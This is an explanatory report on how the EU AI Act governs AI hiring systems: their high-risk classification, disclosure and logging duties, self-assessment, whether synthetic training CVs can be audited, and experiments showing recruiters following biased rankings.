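# The EU AI Act's transparency and human-oversight duties for hiring systems, and whether synthetic data can be audited to meet them

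## High-risk hiring systems and synthetic data

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates both the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them, with stricter rules for systems that could do more harm. Software that filters, ranks or evaluates job applicants is classed as high-risk, the strictest category short of a ban. Its makers must document it, explain it to the employers who use it and design it so that people can oversee it. Makers increasingly build or test this software on synthetic data, such as CVs of invented people. The Act mentions synthetic data only in passing, and it is not obvious how anyone outside the company could check whether the data comply with the law.

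### Risk levels and roles

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026. The Commission's overview, also titled *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the next level down, only if they meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly carry disclosure duties, and the Act sets no rules for the remaining systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

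Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. In hiring, the provider is typically a software company and the deployer an employer or recruitment agency. An employer that builds its own screening tool is both. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that an employer that modifies or rebrands a high-risk system may also take on the provider's obligations. A company outside the EU also counts as a provider if it sells its system in the EU.

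The provider has the heavier duties. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the requirements. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules afterwards.

### Which hiring tools count as high-risk

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Article 6(2) covers systems whose purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, policing and employment.

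Point 4 of that list covers employment. Point 4(a) includes AI systems used to recruit or select people, in particular to target job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates. Point 4(b) includes systems used to make decisions about people already at work, for instance on promotion or dismissal.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) interpret point 4(a) broadly, on the grounds that recruitment is the main way into the labour market and that employers know far more about the process than applicants do. Evaluating a candidate therefore means any assessment of suitability, merit or potential. A tool that appreciably influences the decision, for example by drawing up a shortlist, is covered even if it does not make the decision itself.

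A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a recruiter make the final choice. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so such oversight can hardly exempt them from the category. Splitting the product into modules that look harmless does not work either, because the Commission would assess them together as one system.

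What a provider can do is invoke Article 6(3), which exempts an Annex III system if it does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a preparatory task for an assessment still to come

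The provider makes this judgement alone, but it must document the assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, shortened the registration form but kept these duties.

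Article 6(3) offers no exemption for a system that profiles people. The Act uses the General Data Protection Regulation's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The Commission gives predicting someone's ability to perform a task as an example, and scoring a named applicant for a job is a clear case. In practice, the exemption therefore matters for peripheral recruitment tools, such as interview schedulers, and hardly at all for the central ones.

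One of the draft's examples is a matching tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters scores and a list of the top five candidates. Recruiters may override the tool, but the European Commission still classes it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could lower the ranking of women or candidates with disabilities.

A small design change can make an exempt tool high-risk. For example, a tool that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications supplied by a recruiter is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. It becomes high-risk if it infers the necessary qualifications from a rough description of the post, or if it judges CVs against the job description it wrote.

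A third pair of examples concerns software that looks for inconsistencies in an employer's hiring. The European Commission's *Employment*, an online list of examples for this area, describes as exempt a tool that analyses past decisions using anonymised records. The draft guidelines describe a similar tool that also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the exemption does not apply, even though the tool profiles recruiters rather than applicants.

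The line between exempt and high-risk tools is less clear for CV databases. The European Commission exempts a tool that extracts information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search, but treats as high-risk a tool that searches CV databases by a recruiter's criteria and returns a shortlist. A recruiter who types "five years' experience, Java, Berlin" into the exempt database gets a result that closely resembles a shortlist. The Commission's entry for the exempt database also cites point (d) of Article 6(3) instead of point (a).

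The draft guidelines are not binding, and strictly speaking the final version won't be either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it considers the guidelines a strong indication of the Commission's approach. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, and Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not include them in its 24 November list of official developments, so the May draft remains the best available guide for now.

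### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those for hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many guides to the Act still give the original date. The rules on marking AI-made content follow a separate schedule.

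In the recitals published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislator attributed the delay to late technical standards and other guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. Together, these would have raised compliance costs beyond what keeping the original date could justify. The complaint about standards has some merit. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for harmonised standards, which give companies that follow them a presumption of compliance once the Official Journal cites them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research found that by October 2026 one standard, on quality management, had been published and the rest were still in development.

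Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on sale or in use before the starting date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date for a system is when the first unit of its type and model lawfully reached the market. A provider that sells its first copy of a CV ranker in November 2027 may therefore go on selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

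The size of this gap depends on what counts as a significant change of design. Providers can retrain a ranker every few months on new data, synthetic or otherwise, which changes how it ranks people but not its architecture. Neither the article nor the recital that explains it settles whether such retraining is a significant change of design.

### Three ways to make a synthetic CV

Synthetic data come from rules, a statistical model or a language model rather than from recording real people or events. The program or model that produces them is called the generator. In hiring, synthetic data are usually CVs, but they can also be application forms or sets of interview answers.

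Templates and rules are the simplest way to generate synthetic CVs. A programmer writes sentence frames and lists of job titles, company names and dates, and the program combines them. Rules constrain the combinations, for example by making the end year of a job later than its start year, or by giving every warehouse supervisor at least three years of earlier experience. Everything in the finished CV can be traced to a line that somebody wrote. However, the CVs are repetitive because they pair education and job title only in ways the programmer thought of, and a ranker that handles them well may do poorly on real ones.

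A statistical model generates synthetic records from real ones. Suppose a recruitment agency holds 20,000 past applications, each stored as a row with an age band, degree, sector, years of experience and outcome. The model estimates how these columns vary together and draws new rows from that estimate. One might describe a nurse in her thirties with a diploma, eight years on hospital wards and an invitation to interview. This combination is common, but the row doesn't describe any actual applicant. Such rows are realistic because they reproduce patterns in the source, including any tendency the agency had to reject older applicants. A model that fits its source too closely can also reproduce a real applicant's row almost unchanged.

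A language model can produce a synthetic CV from a written instruction alone. If a user asks for the CV of a bookkeeper in Lyon with six years' experience and a two-year career break, the model returns a page of fluent text with plausible employers and a plausible explanation for the break. It is hard to establish where those details come from, because they reflect the model's training text, which its developer seldom discloses in full. The same instruction can produce a different CV each time, and if the company that hosts the model replaces it with a newer version, the old one may no longer be available to anyone.

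Projects often combine these methods. A statistical model might choose the attributes, a language model might write CVs from them, a filter might discard the CVs that look wrong, and a person or another model might label the rest as suitable or unsuitable. This sequence, from source data and instructions to the finished dataset, is called the data generation pipeline.

### What hiring software uses them for

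A provider can put synthetic CVs to three quite different uses, and a dataset that serves one of them may be useless for another.

During training, the ranker learns from the CVs and their labels, both of which are synthetic. A rule, model or person decided which invented electricians were suitable, and the ranker will learn whatever standard was used to decide.

Performance testing comes later, when the provider runs the system on CVs for which it already knows the right answer. The provider might check whether the system reads employment dates correctly, or whether it ranks a qualified electrician above an unqualified one. Faulty test data don't change the system, but they make it look better than it is. If the test CVs are tidier than the ones people send, the measured accuracy will be higher than what employers get in practice.

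Invented CVs have an advantage over real applications in bias testing, because the provider can make pairs that are identical except for a name, or some other sign of sex, age or origin, and compare the results. Suppose the ranker shortlists 200 of 500 CVs under one set of names and 150 of the same 500 under another. The second group's rate is three quarters of the first's, and if the ranker always gives the same CV the same score, only the names can account for the difference. But real applicants from different groups also differ in other ways, such as their schools, clubs, career breaks and phrasing, and a test that changes only the name will miss any bias linked to those differences. Article 4a, the Act's rule on using sensitive personal data to look for bias, allows that use only if alternatives, including synthetic data, prove inadequate.

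Using synthetic data does not change a system's classification. Classification under Article 6(2) depends on the purpose the provider intends, so a ranker trained only on invented CVs is still high-risk if it is meant for real applicants. The generator that produces the CVs would normally fall outside Annex III, because its purpose is to make data and it never assesses a candidate. The high-risk duties therefore apply to the ranker, and the generator is relevant only to what the ranker's provider has to show about its data.

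### What it would mean to audit them

In an audit, someone outside the team that made the data must be able to trace how it was made, repeat the process or at least draw a fair sample from it, and test the result against a requirement set beforehand. A company that reports good results from tests on its own data has not met this standard.

How hard synthetic data is to audit depends a good deal on the generator. If it uses templates and rules, an auditor who has the code, the word lists and the random seed can regenerate the same 10,000 CVs exactly. With a statistical model, the auditor also needs the real records to judge the fit, and those are personal data that the provider may have no right to hand over. With a language model, the auditor needs the exact instructions, the version and the settings, and may still be unable to get the same CVs twice. The auditor then has to check a sample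 instead, which should include CVs the pipeline discarded. If a filter rejected a third of the CVs as odd, and most of those described people with career breaks, the auditor could not tell from the finished dataset. A record of how a synthetic dataset was made, from its sources to its discards, could be called a generation record, though the Act has no such term.

The stated requirement matters just as much, because an outsider needs to be able to test whether it is met. An outsider can check whether shortlisting rates for paired CVs differ by no more than two percentage points, but almost any set of CVs could pass as "realistic".

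The provider of a hiring system carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among Annex III systems, independent assessment bodies currently deal only with biometric ones, according to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union. An outside audit would therefore have to come from a market surveillance authority that investigates the system after it is on sale, an employer with enough bargaining power to insist on one, or an auditor chosen and paid by the provider. It is unclear whether the documents and access that the Act requires would let any of them audit the synthetic data, or whether a provider could meet every duty on paper with data that nobody else can check.

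## What must be disclosed about a hiring system, and to whom

Under the AI Act, authorities can obtain nearly everything the provider of a hiring system has written down about it, plus the datasets. Employers receive a manual, while applicants receive a notice and, if they ask, an explanation of the decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that incorporates the July changes, shows that the Omnibus kept this structure but reduced the paperwork for mid-sized companies and changed how equality bodies obtain documents. Even authorities may not learn enough about how a provider made its synthetic CVs to check them.

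### The file that authorities can read

The technical documentation is the fullest account the Act requires of a hiring system. Under Article 11, the provider must write it before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. It must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements and give authorities the information they need to check this. Annex IV sets its minimum contents under nine headings, from a general description of the system to the plan for monitoring it after sale.

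Most of the data requirements are under the second heading, on development. Point 2(d) requires datasheets that describe the training datasets in general terms, including their provenance, scope and main characteristics, and explain how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. For synthetic CVs, provenance presumably means the generator and any real records used to build it. Selection or cleaning would cover a filter that removed odd-looking CVs, and labelling would cover the rule, person or model that decided which invented applicants were suitable. Point 2(a) also requires the provider to describe its use of pre-trained systems and third-party tools, which arguably includes a language model that wrote the CVs.

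Read literally, Annex IV lets a provider disclose less about its test data, including synthetic CVs, than about its training data. For testing, point 2(g) requires the procedures, the main characteristics of the validation and testing data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects. It also requires test logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. It does not mention provenance, selection, labelling or cleaning. A strict authority could still require these details under Article 10, the rule on data quality, which covers training, validation and testing data.

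The bigger weakness is that Annex IV asks only for a general description of the datasets. One provider might write that it trained its ranker on "10,000 synthetic CVs generated with a large language model, filtered for quality and labelled by recruitment experts". Another might attach forty pages listing every instruction, the model version, the settings and the number of CVs rejected at each step. The first provider could argue that its sentence is enough. An authority could reply that the file's purpose under Article 11 is to let it assess compliance, and that the sentence doesn't do so. It could then use Article 21, which obliges a provider to answer a reasoned request with all the information necessary to demonstrate conformity, but this works only if the provider kept the details.

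Small and medium-sized enterprises may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified manner, and the Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, the companies that have just outgrown that category. Companies that use the option must fill in a form that the Commission has to draw up. According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union, most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, so the form could matter more in practice than the annex. Article 11 simplifies how a company presents the required elements but does not remove any of them, so the form should still cover provenance and labelling. The detail it requires could range from a page of answers about the generator to a tick in a box marked "synthetic".

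Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the declaration of conformity and the documents on its quality management system available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The datasets are not on this list. Article 17 requires written procedures for managing data, including labelling, filtration and retention, so the provider needs a policy on how long it keeps its CVs, but neither article sets a minimum period for keeping them. In 2035 a provider might therefore hold a signed report on a test set that it deleted in 2029. If a hosted language model wrote the CVs, the provider probably could not reproduce them.

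### The power to demand the data

Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets used to develop a high-risk system, where this is relevant and necessary for their tasks. Access can be remote. This is the Act's most useful power for synthetic data because it lets an authority check the provider's description against the CVs. The authority could count how many invented applicants have career breaks, search for near-duplicates, or ask experienced recruiters to relabel a sample and see how often they disagree.

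The authority can also obtain the high-risk system's source code, but only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has either exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. This provision does not mention the generator, which is normally a separate program. Article 74(12) also does not mention the instructions given to a language model, the CVs that a filter discarded, or the real applications a provider used to fit a statistical model. A provider could argue that it never used any of these to develop the ranker itself.

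That argument might fail, because Article 74 preserves the authorities' powers under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, and Article 21 covers any information needed to demonstrate conformity. But the provider could still make the argument, whereas it would have little ground for withholding the 10,000 CVs in the training set.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also supervises some hiring systems. As amended, Article 75 gives it exclusive competence over a system's provider if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The article also covers systems that form part of a very large online platform. In Osborne Clarke's copy, the new Article 75a allows the AI Office to appoint independent external auditors and to order such a company to explain its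 system and preserve data and documents. A model developer that sells its own CV ranker could therefore face an external audit and an order not to delete the synthetic CVs. A competitor that builds a similar ranker on the same model would usually answer to a national authority.

Under Article 77, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can obtain documentation about a hiring system through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination has occurred, the bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests. The Omnibus made the authority the channel for these requests, but according to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union, the bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

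The authorities mostly keep what they find confidential. Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data and delete the data once they no longer need them. Even if an authority thoroughly examined a provider's synthetic CVs, an employer that uses the ranker still could not repeat the examination.

### What employers receive

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that employers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its limits, the accuracy employers can expect and the metrics used to measure it. They must also describe the human oversight measures and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or threaten people's rights. Where applicable, they must explain how to interpret the output. For instance, a recruiter needs to know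 whether a score of 80 means a candidate meets 80% of the listed requirements or did better than 80% of the other applicants.

The duty to disclose information about data is weak. The instructions must contain, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data "or any other relevant information" about the training, validation and testing datasets. A provider might claim to satisfy this by stating that CVs must be PDF files in English or French. The Act does not expressly require that employers be told when the training or test data were synthetic.

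An employer could instead argue from the accuracy provisions. Suppose the instructions report that the ranker agrees with expert judgement 94% of the time, but every CV in the test was invented. Real CVs are messier, so lower accuracy on them is foreseeable, and Article 13 requires the provider to disclose it. This reading seems right, but it leaves the provider to decide what is foreseeable.

Employers also have a weaker claim than authorities to results for particular groups. The technical documentation for authorities must include the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used. The instructions for employers need to describe performance by group only when appropriate. It is hard to think of a case where this would be inappropriate for a tool that ranks job applicants, but a reluctant provider could use the qualification to argue that it need not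 give employers these results.

An employer can ask for more by contract, such as the datasheets, a sample of the CVs or an independent bias test. A bank that hires thousands of people a year may get them, but a company of forty people will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how missing information affects employers and applicants when a hiring system relies on another company's general-purpose model. If the provider lacks technical information, the employer may struggle to oversee the system, and the applicants bear the consequences. Missing information about a dataset would affect them in the same way.

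Rejected applicants, journalists and rival companies can read the same instructions for use as the employer. Article 49 requires the provider to register its system in an EU database before selling it, and Article 71 opens the entries for hiring systems to the public. Each entry contains the instructions, a copy of the declaration of conformity, and a short description of the system's operating logic and the information it uses. Publishing the instructions increases transparency, but it may also encourage providers to write as little as possible about their data. The short description may not help much, since "information used by the system" could mean only the CVs it receives.

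Public employers must disclose more than private ones. A city council that uses a CV ranker must register its use and publish summaries of two assessments, one of the effects on fundamental rights and, where applicable, one on data protection. Private employers generally have no such duties. Those that provide public services must carry out the fundamental-rights assessment, but they do not have to register it.

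### What workers and applicants can learn

Under Article 26(7) of the Act, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. In hiring, this mainly concerns internal candidates. Article 26(11) also covers outside applicants, because it requires deployers to inform anyone about whom an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions. Neither paragraph requires the employer to disclose more than the fact that it uses the system. A line in the job advertisement would probably be enough, and it would not have to mention data.

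Article 86 requires more disclosure, but only to people who ask for it. It covers decisions that an employer bases on the output of a high-risk system and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, does not already provide it.

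A hotel might tell a rejected applicant for a receptionist job that its ranker scored the application 41 out of 100, mainly because it found no experience with booking software, and that a recruiter then read only the thirty highest-scoring applications. This is a decent explanation, because the applicant learns that no person read the CV and which gap counted against it. But the applicant doesn't learn what data the ranker was trained on, and the hotel may not know either.

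It is unclear when applicants can start to use the right to an explanation. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The same uncertainty affects Article 74. Article 111(2) also generally exempts operators, including employers, of older systems that have not changed, so an applicant rejected by an old ranking system in 2029 may have no right to an explanation under the Act.

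An applicant who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not require it to investigate or to give the applicant access to its findings. A complaint from inside the provider could be more informative, because an engineer who helped make the synthetic CVs knows things that no applicant could discover. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

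### Why the logs do not help

The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic records, but those records don't show where the data came from. Article 12 and the provisions around it show why.

The provider must build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and must decide which events to record. Article 12 defines these events by three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and helping the employer monitor the system in use. The article has no minimum list of events for hiring systems, though it has one for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results.

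The provider and the employer must each keep the system logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Where relevant, the instructions for use describe how the employer can collect, store and interpret the logs. An authority can obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

A useful log entry might show that on 14 March 2028 a recruiter ran version 3.1 of a ranker on 212 applications for a night porter job, that application 87 scored 41 points, and that the recruiter added application 112 to the shortlist by hand. An employer could use a few hundred of these entries to work out how often recruiters depart from the ranking. An applicant who complains within six months could have the score checked. The entries would not show whether the ranker was trained on real or synthetic data about porters.

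The Act's wording also suggests that its logging duties do not cover the synthetic data generator. Article 12 concerns the traceability of the high-risk system's functioning, and Article 19 concerns the logs that system itself generates. The generator is a different program, and it usually runs before the ranker exists. If the provider later retrains the ranker on new synthetic CVs, the log may record a change from version 3.1 to 3.2, but it need not record how those CVs were made.

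Evidence about synthetic data therefore has to go into the technical documentation, the only place where the Act requires the provider to describe a particular dataset's origin. Under point 2(d), the provider could include a full record of how the data was generated, but no provision clearly requires it to.

### Who checks the file before sale

The provider of a recruitment system checks its own file because Article 43(2) applies a procedure called internal control to every area of Annex III except biometrics. This procedure involves no notified body (a designated independent assessor). Under Annex VI, the provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the system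 after sale are consistent with that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and attaches the CE marking.

The annex does not require anyone outside the team that made the synthetic CVs to look at them. It also leaves it to the provider to notice if the documentation describes the data too vaguely.

The Annex VII procedure is much closer to an audit. It applies to biometric systems whose providers cannot or do not rely fully on harmonised standards. The notified body examines the documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing datasets. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. If the training data fail the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Hiring systems follow the internal control procedure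 even where no harmonised standard exists.

There are reasons to let providers assess their own systems. Independent assessment needs enough qualified assessors, and the Official Journal of the European Union lists the late creation of national conformity assessment frameworks among the grounds for the Omnibus. Every substantial modification also requires a new assessment, so a company that changes its ranker often could spend much of its time waiting for a certificate. The provider knows the system best, and it risks a fine if it signs a false declaration. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching its duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority, whichever amount is higher. For smaller companies, the lower amount is the maximum.

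The main objection to these penalties is that they depend on someone discovering the problem. A faulty lift injures people, which prompts an investigation, but an applicant rejected by a faulty ranking system sees only their own rejection email. An authority must evaluate a system once it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, but the provider holds most of the evidence that could give it that reason. Otherwise, an outside audit depends on a customer's contract or on a court ordering disclosure under national procedural law, for instance in a discrimination case.

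The objection to self-assessment is the stronger argument when the data is synthetic. A provider that chose the generator, wrote the filter and approved the labels is poorly placed to notice a flaw common to all three. Synthetic data also reduces one of the usual difficulties with outside audits, which is that the auditor would have to see the personal data of thousands of applicants. That difficulty returns if the data comes from a statistical model trained on real applications. Independent assessment would still not be a complete remedy, because the provider chooses the notified body under Annex VII.

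Under Article 43(6), the Commission can move hiring systems to all or part of the Annex VII procedure through a delegated act, without a new law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. How well internal control prevents harm is difficult to judge while the requirements that providers would be assessing do not yet apply.

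### A ranker trained on 10,000 synthetic CVs

Suppose a provider sells a system that ranks applicants for hotel jobs, when the AI Act's high-risk duties are fully in force. A language model wrote 14,000 CVs, a filter discarded 4,000 as implausible, and a second model labelled the other 10,000 as suitable or unsuitable. The provider trained the system on the labelled CVs and tested it on 1,000 more synthetic ones. A private hotel chain uses it to reject a receptionist who had spent three years caring for a parent.

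| What someone might want to know | The authority | The employer | The rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the ranker assessed this application | Yes, from the logs if they still exist | Yes | Yes, from the notice |
| Why the application failed | The score, if logged, and the system's general logic | The score and whatever explanation the system offers | The ranker's role and the main elements of the decision |
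| How accurate the ranker is | The figures and the signed test reports | The figures in the instructions | The same figures, from the public database |
| That the training CVs were synthetic | Yes, from the technical documentation | Only if the instructions mention it | Only if the instructions or the employer mention it |
| How the second model labelled the CVs | Yes, though perhaps only in outline | Only by contract | No |
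| The 10,000 CVs themselves | Yes, if the provider kept them | Only by contract | No |
| The 4,000 discarded CVs | Perhaps, if the provider kept them | Only by contract | No |

The last row could matter most. Suppose 2,600 of the discarded CVs contained a long career break, because the filter treated employment gaps as a sign of bad data. The ranker would then have been trained on few good receptionists with a gap like the applicant's, and might have learned to score such people lower. The provider could truthfully state in its documentation that it had removed implausible CVs. An authority that examined the 10,000 remaining CVs would find few career breaks, but might attribute this to the language model rather than the filter.

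To find the cause, the authority would need to request the filter and the discarded CVs, and the provider would need to have kept them. If they were gone, the authority could still use the ranker to score a few hundred CVs with and without a three-year break. This would show whether the ranker penalises career breaks, but not what in its training caused the penalty.

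## Human oversight of hiring systems in law and in experiments

The AI Act relies on recruiters being able to catch a ranking system's mistakes, which they can do by reading the CV alongside the score. In experiments, however, people who make hiring decisions with biased software tend to reproduce its bias, sometimes even when they know about it. Data protection law separately restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

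### What Article 14 requires

The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 14 but did not change its wording, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A recruiter who has one afternoon to review 300 applications will foreseeably accept a ranking without reading much, so a provider shouldn't design only for careful users.

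The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might stop the software from sending a rejection until someone has opened the application. A measure for the employer might require recruiters to read a random sample of low-scoring CVs every week.

The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

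- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

A recruiter can easily move a candidate from twelfth place to third, but if the software shows only the top thirty of 300 applications, the recruiter does not see the other 270 and has no occasion to override their scores. In the typical pipeline that Punzi and colleagues describe, people first take part in the last of five stages, after software has drawn up the shortlist. A provider could argue that the recruiter can always open the full list, but Article 14 does not settle whether that is enough for human oversight.

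The Act mentions a "stop" button that halts the system in a safe state. For software that ranks job applicants, a safe state would presumably mean that applications wait in a queue and no rejection emails go out.

The provision on automation bias is weak if read alone, because overseers could be aware of the tendency and still give in to it. A line of warning text above the ranking might satisfy the provision. An authority could argue more strongly from the word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph that recruiters who almost never correct the ranker's errors are not overseeing it effectively, even if the screen displays a warning.

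### Whom the employer must appoint

Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A recruiter who has never hired a nurse may lack the competence to question a ranking of nurses. A recruiter who needs a manager's signature to interview a low-scoring candidate arguably lacks the authority.

The Act leaves employers free to organise their own staff, so it sets no minimum number of overseers and no minimum time per application. An overseer who spends one minute on each of 300 applications needs five hours. Employers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

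The Act requires only one suitable overseer for a hiring system. The two-person rule in Article 14(5) is commonly said to cover hiring decisions, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. An employer can still choose to use two overseers, though a second recruiter who sees the same score before judging the candidate may make the same mistake.

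### Professionals who knew the advice was discriminatory

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The applicants in the experiment were 528 members of the public who, in February 2023, spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and then played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers trained models on the results to predict who would do well. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

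Each professional then chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair model and 477 had advice from the generic one. Those in human resources hired people for the adding task and earned more if their hire had done well at it. Those in banking lent money and earned what the borrower returned.

These overseers were better informed than many recruiters will be. The researchers told them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also broke down each recommendation, showing, for example, two plus signs next to "male" and two minus signs next to "female". In principle, they could understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it.

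Participants followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as much as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair model did not remove nationality bias.

This is surprising because the participants deferred so little to either model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the models' weak influence on individual choices was enough to reverse the direction of gender bias across the group. An employer that counted only how often its recruiters disagreed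 with the model would have thought oversight was working well.

Some participants may have accepted discriminatory advice because it paid. The generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (91% against 85%), and most participants would have earned more by following either model throughout. But employers also reward recruiters for successful hires, so the same temptation exists at work. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The authority to override that Article 26(2) requires may achieve little if recruiters believe the company wants them to follow the ranking.

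### Choosing from a biased shortlist

People followed biased advice much more closely in an experiment led by the University of Washington. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 adults in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

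Participants first chose candidates without advice, then saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had set in advance. Some recommendations were balanced, some favoured only one group, and some had a moderate bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on how strongly three real language models favoured White candidates when ranking CVs, and also tested the reverse bias for comparison. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant picked mostly White candidates.

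| What the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates more often | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Non-White candidates more often | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

The differences between the first two rows are not statistically significant, so participants showed no clear racial preference unless the AI's recommendations were racially biased. When the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations closely, and Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between the recommendations and participants' choices. Participants resisted somewhat only when the AI recommended a single group every time.

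Participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant were still influenced by them in some cases. For some jobs, their choices hardly changed when the AI strongly favoured the group that fitted common stereotypes, but changed by 49.3% on average when it favoured the other group. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, although most participants had little of it and the analysis was exploratory.

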